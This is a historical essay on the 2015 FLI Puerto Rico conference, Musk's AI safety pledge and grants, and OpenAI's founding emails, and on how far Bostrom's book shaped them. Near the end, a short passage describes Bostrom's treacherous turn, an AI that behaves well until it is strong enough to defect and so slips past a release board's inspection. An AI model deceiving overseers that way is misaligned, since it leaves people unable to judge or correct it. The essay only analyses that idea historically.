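Emerj thought it likely that Musk's tweet had increased sales of *Superintelligence*. The timing supports this, since the book reached the New York Times science list for August 2014, the month of the tweet, before the American edition was out. In November 2015 Khatchadourian wrote that Bostrom had "the status of a sage" among Silicon Valley's elite. He also thought the book was not meant to be deeply original, and that Bostrom's achievement was to bring analytic philosophy to a mess of ideas from the margins of academic life. If these judgements are right, Bostrom and Musk helped each other, because the book gave Musk a respectable source to cite and Musk brought it readers that a book of dense philosophy would not have found by itself.

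Musk also recommended Tim Urban's long two-part essay on AI, published on Urban's blog Wait But Why. On 23 January 2015, about a week after FLI announced his gift, Musk called it a "good primer" on the exponential advance of technology. On 26 February he called it an "excellent and funny intro article about Artificial Superintelligence". Emerj described it as a good overview of the main risks for people who hadn't read Bostrom and Kurzweil regularly. The book's influence is harder to trace among founders who learned the subject from Urban, because they would have met Kurzweil's forecasts of exponential progress and Bostrom's warnings together, with no particular reason to remember which ideas came from whom.

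## The Puerto Rico conference and Musk's $10 million

On 15 January 2015, FLI announced that Musk had pledged $10 million for AI safety research. Eleven days earlier, he and Bostrom had spoken in the same session of an FLI conference in Puerto Rico. The pledge came five months after Musk's tweets about *Superintelligence*. Because the tweets cost him nothing, the pledge is better evidence of how seriously he took the danger, though not necessarily of where he learned about it.

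### The conference

FLI was less than a year old. Its founders included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had taken up the subject years before Bostrom's book came out. They launched FLI in May 2014 with a public event at MIT, where Tallinn spoke alongside the geneticist George Church and the physicist Frank Wilczek, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. Volunteers did almost all the work. FLI raised $201,329 in 2014 and spent $22,410, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

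The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn alone paid for it, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). CSER, the Cambridge centre he had also co-founded, helped organise it. FLI wanted AI researchers from universities and companies to meet specialists in economics, law and ethics, and to agree on research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its dangers. It kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. A LessWrong member pointed out in *Slides online from The Future of AI* that FLI had not announced the meeting publicly until it was over.

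The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the programme and organisers. The scientific committee's eleven members included DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman; Peter Norvig, Google's director of research; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig. Nobody from FHI or MIRI was on the committee. That probably helped, because AI researchers who would have ignored a philosopher's warning had less reason to ignore a meeting that the heads of DeepMind were helping to run.

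FLI named 79 people in the caption to the group photograph, the same number of participants it gave in its annual report, so the list is probably complete. Bostrom came with several FHI colleagues, including Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Nate Soares and Katja Grace came from MIRI's circle in Berkeley. Dileep George and Scott Phoenix represented Vicarious, in which Musk had invested. Ilya Sutskever, who would help found OpenAI that December, also attended. Neither Gates nor Altman is on the list, so if Bostrom's argument spread at the conference, it reached Musk directly but Gates and Altman only through others.

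Musk and Bostrom spoke on Sunday afternoon, 4 January, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The other speakers were Tallinn and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Yudkowsky, Vernor Vinge, Legg and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London sat on the panel. The questions on the programme included how to contain a superintelligent machine and whether "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term, was possible. Musk therefore heard Bostrom alongside people whose work Bostrom had drawn on, and a listener could have credited the ideas to any of them.

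FLI later posted slides from Bostrom, Selman and Tallinn but none from Musk, and the content of his talk is not public. The organisers left more than two hours each afternoon for "free play" and small discussions on the beach. What people said to Musk outside his talk is not public either.

### The open letter

According to FHI, Russell, Tegmark and Dewey wrote the first draft of an open letter and a longer accompanying document on research priorities. Through Dewey, Bostrom's institute contributed to the text from the start. FLI circulated the letter to people at the conference and published it on 12 January.

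The signatories agreed that AI was advancing steadily and would affect society more and more. They asked for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That is the control problem in everyday language, without any mention of extinction. The longer document divided the work into four parts:

1. *Verification* asks whether engineers built a system correctly.
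2. *Validity* asks whether they built the right system, since a program can meet its specification perfectly and still do harm.
3. *Security* concerns attacks and tampering.
4. *Control* asks whether people can still correct a system after building it wrongly.

Much of the document was about near-term problems, including autonomous weapons, privacy, lost jobs and self-driving cars that must choose between a small risk of a serious accident and a large risk of a minor one. Superintelligence came up near the end, where the drafters quoted Horvitz on the possibility of losing control of machines that "do not act in accordance with human wishes".

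The letter's breadth attracted signatures. More than 5,000 people had signed by the time FHI wrote its account, and the Future of Life Institute counted 8,600 at the end of the year. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Musk, the founders of DeepMind, and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The sceptic Oren Etzioni could also sign without contradicting himself, because the letter didn't require anyone to believe in an intelligence explosion or a treacherous turn. A signature is therefore poor evidence that someone had accepted Bostrom's argument.

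### The pledge

Three days after FLI published the letter, it announced Musk's gift. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reprinted his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and so was committing $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial for humanity. He did not mention Bostrom or the book. In a press release six months later, reproduced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), FLI went further and attributed the gift to the "widespread agreement" that Musk saw in the letter.

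The timing fits that account, but FLI had a reason to prefer it. It wanted AI researchers to apply for the money, and they were more likely to do so if the programme looked like their own idea. FHI, which had its own reason to prefer its version, gave a different account. It listed Musk's decision as an outcome of the conference and said it was glad to see the kind of research it had promoted, through *Superintelligence* among other things, gain acceptance among AI researchers.

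Neither version explains why Musk was worried, because he had been expressing his worry publicly since June 2014. The letter could at most explain why he gave the money in January and why he chose research grants. When he announced that AI researchers had persuaded him, he was already advising two institutes that wanted this research. He had been an adviser to CSER since 2014, and CSER (2015) reported the gift under a headline calling him a "CSER advisor". He also sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and was still an adviser there seven years later, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (2022).

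Newspapers were less interested in the researchers. The Christian Science Monitor wrote in *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) that Musk had donated the money "to help save the world – or so he thinks".

### The competition

That same month, FLI opened a competition offering about $6 million, the first wave of the $10 million programme, to researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Projects could last up to three years from September 2015. Small teams could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and a second type of grant would fund new centres working on policy and forecasting. Experts would review the proposals confidentially, as they do for American government science agencies. CSER said most of the money would go to technical work on AI, and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

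About 300 people and groups applied for a total of $105 million, almost fifteen times what FLI eventually awarded. Dewey helped run the competition. The Open Philanthropy Project, a joint effort of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, observed it, having made AI risk a priority in March 2015. Its staff read the first-round proposals with help from Dario Amodei, whom Altman had thanked for comments on his February blog post, and concluded that $6 million was too little. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the project added $1,186,000.

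Part of the problem was how Musk had structured his gift. He had capped this round at $6 million and required FLI to spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted equal sums in each year of their projects. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the panel funded a one-year project costing $200,000. That would leave $1.8 million of the first year's budget for three-year projects, which would use the same amount in each of the next two years. The total would then be

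$0.2m + 3 × $1.8m = $5.6m

and FLI could not spend the other $400,000 unless it found projects that started later. Every short project widened the gap. With the extra money, FLI could fund short projects without worrying about this, and GiveWell's staff also persuaded several applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

GiveWell was pleased with the results but had some complaints. FLI was raising money from the people who were helping it judge proposals, and GiveWell thought FLI had overestimated how many were strong. FLI had also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. GiveWell suspected that this had put off some leading researchers and might explain why deep learning, the technique behind much of the field's recent progress, was under-represented among the winners.

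Amodei, who had read Altman's draft, joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for eleven proposals that would probably not have reached the second round without him. Ten reached it and four won grants, so he influenced how Musk's money was spent in this competition.

### Who received the money

FLI announced 37 winning teams on 1 July 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, put the total funding at about $7 million over three years, from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Fortune (2015) wrongly described all of it as part of Musk's $10 million, although more than $1 million came from the Open Philanthropy Project.

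FLI's published totals differ. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The 37 amounts listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, which is the total used in the table.

| Recipient | Grants | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Oxford–Cambridge centre (Bostrom) | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22.4% |
| Other Oxford projects | 3 | $471,882 | 7.0% |
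| Stanford | 5 | $770,341 | 11.5% |
| Carnegie Mellon | 2 | $400,000 | 6.0% |
| University of California, Berkeley | 2 | $392,727 | 5.9% |
| MIRI | 2 | $299,310 | 4.5% |
| Everyone else | 22 | $2,870,570 | 42.8% |

The $1.5 million for the joint centre was the largest grant, more than four times the next one, which went to Russell for work on machines that learn human values. Its share is 21% or 23% under the Future of Life Institute's other totals. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the centre under Bostrom's name alone, so it isn't clear how much of the money reached Cambridge. In a news report reproduced as Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (2015), Bostrom said the centre would study what happens as AI systems surpass people in most fields, and which policies might reduce the danger.

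The University of Oxford said in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the grant would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. It added that this growth followed Bostrom's best-seller, "which was endorsed by both Elon Musk and Bill Gates". Bostrom praised Musk for having "decided to actually do something about it". A university press office has good reason to link a famous donor to a famous book, but this one was also in a position to know how much the book's reputation contributed to FHI's growth.

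Many of the other projects had little to do with Bostrom's argument. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon received $200,000 to make AI systems explain their decisions to people. Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, received $136,918 to study how people could keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons, and Michael Webb of Stanford studied AI's effects on the economy. Some projects were closer to the book. Seth Baum received $100,000 to model the steps by which people might build superintelligence and to estimate how likely each step was. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 to study superintelligent systems that keep to human interests. Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts, a project on when machines might match people and what would follow.

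When Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme in April 2017, FLI reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that recipients had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Dewey, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, thought four of the projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Open Philanthropy worried that some researchers had described work they would have done anyway as safety research. It also thought that some of the six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead without the programme, and it would not have wanted to fund any of the six directly. The reviewers avoided naming projects, so it is unclear whether the Oxford–Cambridge centre was among them.

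### How much of the $10 million arrived

Musk pledged $10 million, which is not the same as paying it. Inside Philanthropy's *Musk Foundation* states that his foundation gave FLI the full amount in 2015. FLI's own tax filings don't support this. Here are the contributions that FLI reported from all its donors, Musk included:

| Year | Contributions | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,106,459 | $1,704,686 |
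| 2016 | $3,290,120 | $2,713,185 |
| 2017 | $2,304,798 | $1,952,106 |
| 2018 | $2,719,565 | $2,991,793 |

FLI did not report receiving $10 million in any year up to 2020. By the end of 2017, it had reported less than $8 million in total from all donors since its founding.

A likely explanation is that much of the money never passed through FLI's accounts. FLI thanked the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for managing a donor-advised fund that had made its grants possible. A donor to such a fund gives money to a host charity and can take the tax deduction at once. The host then pays out grants over later years on the advice of the donor or someone the donor has chosen. This would explain why FLI described its winners as "recommended for funding". FLI's annual report gives its 2015 spending as $2.9 million, with 89% of this (about $2.6 million) going to the research grants, but its tax return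 for the year shows total expenses of only $1.7 million. Unless the two documents count spending differently, the fund must have sent some of the grants straight to the universities. If Musk's foundation did pay $10 million in 2015, it probably paid the fund.

Musk's rule that FLI spend $2 million a year also makes it unlikely that he paid FLI all at once. According to Open Philanthropy, the way FLI was funded meant that researchers received their three-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for some of them to plan and hire.

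Subtracting Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 from the sum of the 37 grants leaves about $5.5 million for Musk's share of the first round. FLI said in July 2015 that it would spend the other $4 million of his programme on whichever areas turned out to be most promising. It held a second round in 2018, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*, but FLI's public accounts don't show how much of that money came from Musk. Fortune reported in December 2022 that the Musk Foundation had sent FLI $4 million, which matches the unspent part of the 2015 programme, but nothing shows that the two are connected. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* credits Musk with funding the first academic grant programme in AI safety but gives no amount. It is unclear whether he paid the rest of his pledge.

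### What the gift shows

Musk had previously dealt with his worry by buying stakes in AI companies so that he could watch them. Now he was paying other people to work on the problem, which was close to what Bostrom had asked for. But MIRI, CSER and FLI were asking for much the same thing, and Musk was advising two of them. The gift shows that he had accepted the case for safety research, but not who had made it to him.

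Musk credited AI researchers and not Bostrom, but this is weaker evidence against the book's influence than it looks. He was announcing a competition for computer scientists, and naming other computer scientists was the obvious way to reassure them. When he recommended reading to the public in August 2014, he named Bostrom. He may have believed both that the book had explained the danger well and that the letter had shown the experts were ready to work on it. A private message from January 2015 would be better evidence of what influenced him than a press release.

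Musk set the total, the yearly limit and the general purpose, but a panel of reviewers chose the winners, so it would also be a mistake to treat the $1.5 million as his thanks to Bostrom. Oxford credited both Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project with funding the centre. Dewey, an FHI employee, had helped to draft the research priorities and run the competition in which FHI won the largest grant, but no evidence suggests that he influenced that decision. GiveWell, whose representatives attended the final meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing safety field. However, GiveWell had its own connection to Dewey. It disclosed that one of its analysts was his friend and former colleague, and that five of the applicants were or had been associated with FHI.

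The grant to the joint centre roughly fits a simple story in which ideas went from Oxford to Musk and money came back, with a committee in between. The programme as a whole fits it poorly, since about 70% of the money went to people outside Oxford. MIRI, another possible source of Musk's ideas, received a fifth as much as the joint centre.

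## Emails and legal papers from OpenAI's founding

Altman and Musk planned OpenAI in private emails between May and December 2015, many of which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. Neither man mentions Bostrom or *Superintelligence* in the released emails. Both took the danger of AI for granted by May 2015, but they wrote about Google and DeepMind more often than about extinction. Private messages are usually better evidence of someone's reasons than tweets or press releases. Altman wanted Musk's money, though, so he had reason to emphasize what Musk already feared.

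### How the emails became public

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a non-profit founded for the good of humanity into a business. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so no court has decided whose account of the founding is right.

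OpenAI published selected emails twice in 2024. In March it wanted to show that Musk had endorsed its fundraising and had tried to make it part of Tesla, as Fortune (2024) reported. In December, OpenAI (2024) published more of them in a post called *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, under headings that argued its case. Other emails became public through the lawsuit. They include Altman's plan of June 2015, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*, and his first message on the subject, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* transcribed from the court file.

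More documents became public during the trial. In *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told lawyers to make each day's admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, written for The Verge, describes the exhibits released on 29 and 30 April. It is the source for two of the most useful exchanges, from October and November 2015, which it partly quotes and partly summarises.

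### Altman's proposal, May and June 2015

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought he could recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. Some kind of non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. The project would obey all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

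Altman did not explain why anybody would want to stop AI, and Musk did not ask. Altman had published his first blog post on the danger of AI three months earlier, and Musk had been warning about it since 2014. The email is good evidence that both men were worried about AI, but it contains nothing about where either of them got the concern.

Altman also didn't explain why someone other than Google should build AI, which doesn't follow from the claim that nobody can stop it. One possible reason is that Google might take fewer precautions than a non-profit would and build a machine that nobody controls. Another is that the machine might do exactly what Google wanted, so that Google itself would be the danger. These worries call for different remedies, and Altman didn't distinguish them.

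He sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab's mission would be to "create the first general AI" and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought a "distributed" future looked safer than the alternatives. He also wanted the lab to treat safety as "a first-class requirement". The lab would begin with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and a board of five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious.

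Altman proposed a board of himself, Musk, Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation, Good Ventures, was helping to run the Open Philanthropy Project. Three of the five had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* within the previous year, which might mean Altman was looking for people who accepted its argument. But the other four were all billionaires, and a start-up investor raising money for a non-profit would have thought of them anyway.

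Two parts of the plan concern safety directly. Altman wanted to separate the researchers' pay from what they built, so that they would have less to gain from any particular result. He proposed a salary plus shares in Y Combinator, whose value depended on hundreds of other companies. He also suggested waiting until the lab was going to release a "regulation letter", which he and Musk had evidently already discussed, with a message about "what sort of constraints the world needs". He was happy to leave Musk's name off it. In his blog post that March, Altman had asked governments to regulate superhuman AI. By June he wanted to start building before asking for rules, because he expected more people to support the letter once it was out.

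Musk's answer to all of this was "Agree on all".

### The safety board and Musk's November emails

In October, Altman proposed that Musk commit $100 million and asked about a further $30 million over five years, according to Field. He hoped to have Gates "locked down next week" as a donor, and doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would give anything because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. He also proposed a safety board that would begin with himself and Musk and might add up to three more members over the following year. Altman called the board the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous.

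The phrase comes from safes and missile launchers that need two people to turn separate keys. Researchers would still decide what to build, but the safety board would have to agree before they released it. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to pay for something that went in "the wrong direction". In Field's account, he did not comment on the safety board.

Altman turned the idea into a legal proposal on 20 November. The lab, then called YC AI, would be a non-profit registered in Delaware. Its board would consist of Musk, Altman, two outsiders and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference. The board would have to consent before the lab released any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and this rule would be written into the bylaws and the researchers' contracts. Musk did not address the rule in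 his reply. He wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, and thought it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with a charity alongside it.

OpenAI published this exchange in a December 2024 post, under a heading about Musk questioning the non-profit. The sentence about the safety of humanity became public only because it was in the message he was answering.

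Field described another November email in which Musk instead suggested an "independent, pure play 501c3", a charity under the American tax code, devoted to "the positive advent of strong AI distributed widely to humanity". Musk had just had a call with Brockman. Brockman thanked him for a call on 22 November, so the email probably dates from about then, a couple of days after Musk had favoured an ordinary company. OpenAI's post printed the earlier email but left this one out of its section on that month.

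The email also contains the plainest private statement of Musk's motives from 2015. If he really believed that AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", he wrote, "action should follow belief". He would give the lab whatever time was useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla, and would admit publicly that he was involved, though this would shock many people. This meets one of the tests for uptake better than the FLI pledge did, because he was offering his own time and reputation. Musk had used almost the same phrase at MIT thirteen months earlier, but "near-term" was new, and in January he had said that the danger was "not immediate". He may have come to think AI was closer, or he may have meant only that no other threat of the next few decades was as bad.

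In the same email Musk proposed calling the lab "Freemind", to convey that anybody could use what it built. He thought DeepMind had a "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", a reference to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* that gives its owner power over everybody else but corrupts them. Altman suggested "Axon" or a name related to the mathematician Alan Turing. Musk liked the idea of a Turing reference but wanted to avoid the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because it sounded "too much like we are replacing humans".

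Brockman wrote on 22 November that he hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million to avoid sounding "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. According to OPB, he eventually gave about $38 million.

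### The December drafts and the founding certificate

On 8 December, three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the announcement's opening. OpenAI would be a non-profit that advanced digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no need to make money for investors. It would spread AI as widely as possible "as an extension of all individual human wills", so that its power was "not overly concentrated". Altman sent back a tighter version an hour later. He kept Musk's first sentence almost word for word, kept the reference to individual wills, and wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Field thought the published text stayed close to Musk's draft.

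Neither draft includes the words "safety", "risk" or "threat", though in June Altman had called safety a first-class requirement and in November Musk had called AI an existential threat. The most likely reason is that the release was meant for recruiting. Musk wrote that its "whole point" was "to attract top talent", and many AI researchers disliked talk of extinction, which FLI's open letter had left out too. The opening paragraph is therefore poor evidence that the founders had stopped worrying, and more likely reflects what they thought would appeal to researchers.

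OpenAI's lawyers created the company on the same day. The certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI later attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for the State of California, reached Delaware's Division of Corporations on 8 December 2015. Under its purpose clause, the corporation exists to fund research, development and distribution of technology related to AI. The clause states that the technology will benefit the public and that the corporation will try to "open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Nobody may profit privately, and if the corporation closes, its assets must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

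The 2015 certificate does not mention AGI, safety or humanity. However, Field, describing an exhibit she identified as the articles filed that day, quoted a different purpose: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". That wording matches the mission in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that Altman sent Musk in draft in April 2018. The exhibit also refers to distributing technology, where the 2015 certificate refers to open-sourcing it. Field was probably quoting a later restatement, since restated certificates normally give the original filing date. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the state, *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (California Attorney General, 2025), refers to the mission "as currently codified" in the certificate, which is consistent with there having been earlier versions.

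In 2015 the founders filed an ordinary charity's purpose clause with a promise about open source. The wording that sounds very like Bostrom's common good principle came later, though it is easy to assume that the founders wrote his principle into OpenAI's original legal papers.

The certificate doesn't mention safety, but that doesn't mean much either, since lawyers write such clauses to satisfy the tax authorities. Altman had said the rule on dangerous technology would go in the bylaws. The table of contents in the copy OpenAI sent to California has headings for committees, officers, insurance and grants, but none for safety or the release of technology, though a clause could still sit under one of the general headings. In the 2017 form, OpenAI wrote that it wanted "to help the world build safe AI technology" and to distribute the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. It listed Musk,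 Altman, Christopher Clark and Jonathan Levy as its directors and officers. Altman had once planned seats for Gates and Sutskever, but neither had one.

### Danger to humanity and rivalry with Google

The founders gave two kinds of reason for starting OpenAI, and the emails allow a rough separation of them.

| Date in 2015 | Danger to humanity | Google, DeepMind or concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
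| 25 May | Whether anyone can stop AI | Someone other than Google should be first |
| 24 June | Safety as a requirement; letter on regulation | AI for individual empowerment |
| October | Safety board as a "second key" | None in Field's account |
| 20 November | Board consent for dangerous technology | None |
| About 22 November | "Existential threat" | DeepMind's "one-ring" approach; Google's spending |
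| 8 December | None | Power in too few hands |
| 11 December | None | DeepMind trying to keep researchers from joining |

By December the founders were hiring, and they no longer wrote about the danger to humanity or about governance. Some of their emails reflect ordinary competition for employees. On 11 December Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone in OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the project, and asked whether he could raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He reported that the staff were cheerful because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon Musk told the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned" by organisations they knew well.

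Neither fear of extinction nor the wish to beat Google explains the plan by itself. People who feared only extinction could have paid for more safety research, which was cheaper. Musk was already doing that through FLI. The plan instead added another laboratory trying to be the first to build general AI. People who only wanted to beat Google would hardly have proposed a board that could block their own releases, or promised to support regulation of their own work.

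The argument for spreading AI widely depends on the belief that concentrated control of AI is itself dangerous. A company or person with sole control of a superhuman machine could rule everyone else permanently, which would count as an existential risk even if nobody died. Altman's February blog post described a different danger, a machine indifferent to people. Spreading AI widely might prevent a dictatorship, but it would not make the machines safer, and it could make matters worse if one careless owner is enough to cause a disaster.

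OpenAI's founders' suspicion of DeepMind is most consistent with a fear of concentrated power. All three DeepMind founders had engaged with the safety argument, helping with the Puerto Rico conference and signing FLI's letter. In the released emails of 2015, neither Musk nor Altman accuses DeepMind of being careless. Musk objected to one company having so much power. In February 2016 he put it more strongly, writing to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won.

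In April 2016 Musk combined the two motives in a reply he drafted for a New York Times journalist. He wrote that it was wise to approach AI with caution and to make sure that no one company or person controlled it, and "that is why we created OpenAI". He was answering Zuckerberg, who had called his fears "hysterical", so he had a reason to present his motives as favorably as possible. Testifying ten years later, he traced OpenAI to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page (Fortune, 2026), but Page's name does not appear in the released emails from 2015.

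### Bostrom's name and vocabulary

Neither Bostrom's name nor the title of his book appears in the founders' 2015 emails or in the later messages released with them in 2024. Field doesn't mention either in her descriptions of the exhibits from 29 and 30 April 2026. A mention may still exist, because parts of the published emails are redacted and lawyers introduced more exhibits in May.

Some of the field's vocabulary does appear, mostly after OpenAI had opened:

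- *Existential threat* is in Musk's email of November 2015, and he had been using the phrase in public for a year.
- *Hard takeoff* is in an email by Sutskever of 2 January 2016. He was answering an outsider's criticism of OpenAI's openness and summarising an article the critic had sent, so the term may have come from there.
- *Super intelligences* turns up in June 2017, when Sutskever was explaining self-play, a method in which programs improve by competing with one another. He presented it as an opportunity and not as a warning.
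- *AGI dictatorship* is in a long email that Sutskever and Brockman sent in September 2017, during a quarrel over who would run a planned for-profit company. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one, and told Musk that his own terms would let him do the same. The idea is close to Bostrom's singleton, though they did not use his word.

The closest match to the book's arguments is in a draft announcement that Altman sent Musk in March 2019. It lists "machines pursuing goals misspecified by their operator" among the dangers of AGI, and warns that a competitive race would make it hard to put safety first. By then OpenAI had employed a safety team for at least a year, so the wording could have come from that team. None of the released emails mentions the treacherous turn, the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, an intelligence explosion or paperclips.

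Holden Karnofsky, who was part of the earlier discussions, does come up. In September 2017, Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and OpenAI, reported that Karnofsky disliked the idea of a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a charity. Karnofsky had read Altman's blog post in draft, and by March 2019 he was on OpenAI's board. So Altman kept in touch with people who knew the safety argument well, and he could have absorbed it through them without citing a book in an email.

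The absence of Bostrom from the emails is weak evidence. Each side picked documents for a dispute about whether OpenAI had promised to remain a non-profit, and a message recommending a book would have helped neither. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026) reported that the judge narrowed the evidence further in rulings before the trial. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that she made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers. Much of the planning also took place in conversation. Musk's first reply to Altman was an invitation to talk, and several later emails refer to phone calls.

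A small calculation shows how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that if the book had shaped the founders' plans there was a 10% chance that a released email would name it, and that if it had not the chance was 2%. Someone who began with even odds, and then found no mention, would put the probability that the book mattered at

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.98) = 0.48

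which is hardly lower than before.

The absence of Bostrom's arguments from the emails is somewhat more significant than the absence of his name. The emails do contain the founders' safety plans, and an argument they had taken to heart might have shaped those plans even if they did not credit it. Altman's second key protects against people who would publish something dangerous, but it works only if the board can tell that a system is dangerous. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, a system behaves well until it is strong enough to do otherwise. Such a system would pass the board's inspection, and might act before it was released. Altman had read Bostrom's book and publicly recommended it eight months before he proposed this safeguard, which does not address the treacherous turn.

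## What the participants said later

The 2015 emails contain plans for a laboratory but very little about how its founders came to fear AI. Most of what the public knows about that comes from accounts the founders gave eight or more years later to biographers, reporters and a jury. Demis Hassabis, Larry Page and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the main figures in these accounts, and Bostrom hardly comes up.

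By then Musk and Altman were rivals, and each had reasons to tell the story his own way. The table lists the main claims, roughly how many years later each was made, and relevant statements from 2014 and 2015.

| Claim | Who told it | Years later | Evidence from 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis alerted Musk to the danger in 2012 | A biographer and reporters, 2023 | 11 | Musk said in June 2014 that he invested in AI to watch it |
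| Page's insult led to OpenAI | Musk, 2026 | 11 | Musk feared Page by May 2015, but no document mentions the insult |
| Musk had the idea for OpenAI | Musk, 2026 | 11 | Altman proposed it by email in May 2015 |
| Altman wanted to build AGI in 2014 | Altman, 2025 | 11 | None known |
| Yudkowsky mattered to the decision to start OpenAI | Altman, 2023 | 8 | Altman thanked MIRI's director in February 2015 |
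| Altman mirrored Musk's views to win his trust | Musk's lawsuit, 2024 | 9 | Altman published his views three months before he proposed the lab |

### Hassabis at the rocket factory

Walter Isaacson, who wrote a biography of Musk with his cooperation, traced Musk's fear of AI to 2012. According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from the biography in Time, Musk met Hassabis at a conference that year, and Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory. In the canteen, Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation ruined the Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, because machines might surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. After almost a minute of silence, Musk decided that Hassabis might be right, and he invested $5 million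 in DeepMind so that he could monitor it.

Three months later The New York Times published much the same story. In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reported that Musk wanted to colonize Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them, a danger they wrote that Musk hadn't considered before.

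The two versions differ enough that the exact words are unreliable. Both men also come out of the story well. In it, Hassabis, who runs a leading AI company, raises the alarm, and Musk, who made money on DeepMind, invests as a precaution. But Musk gave the same reason for his AI investments on CNBC in June 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out and long before either man was telling the story to biographers, which supports the main point.

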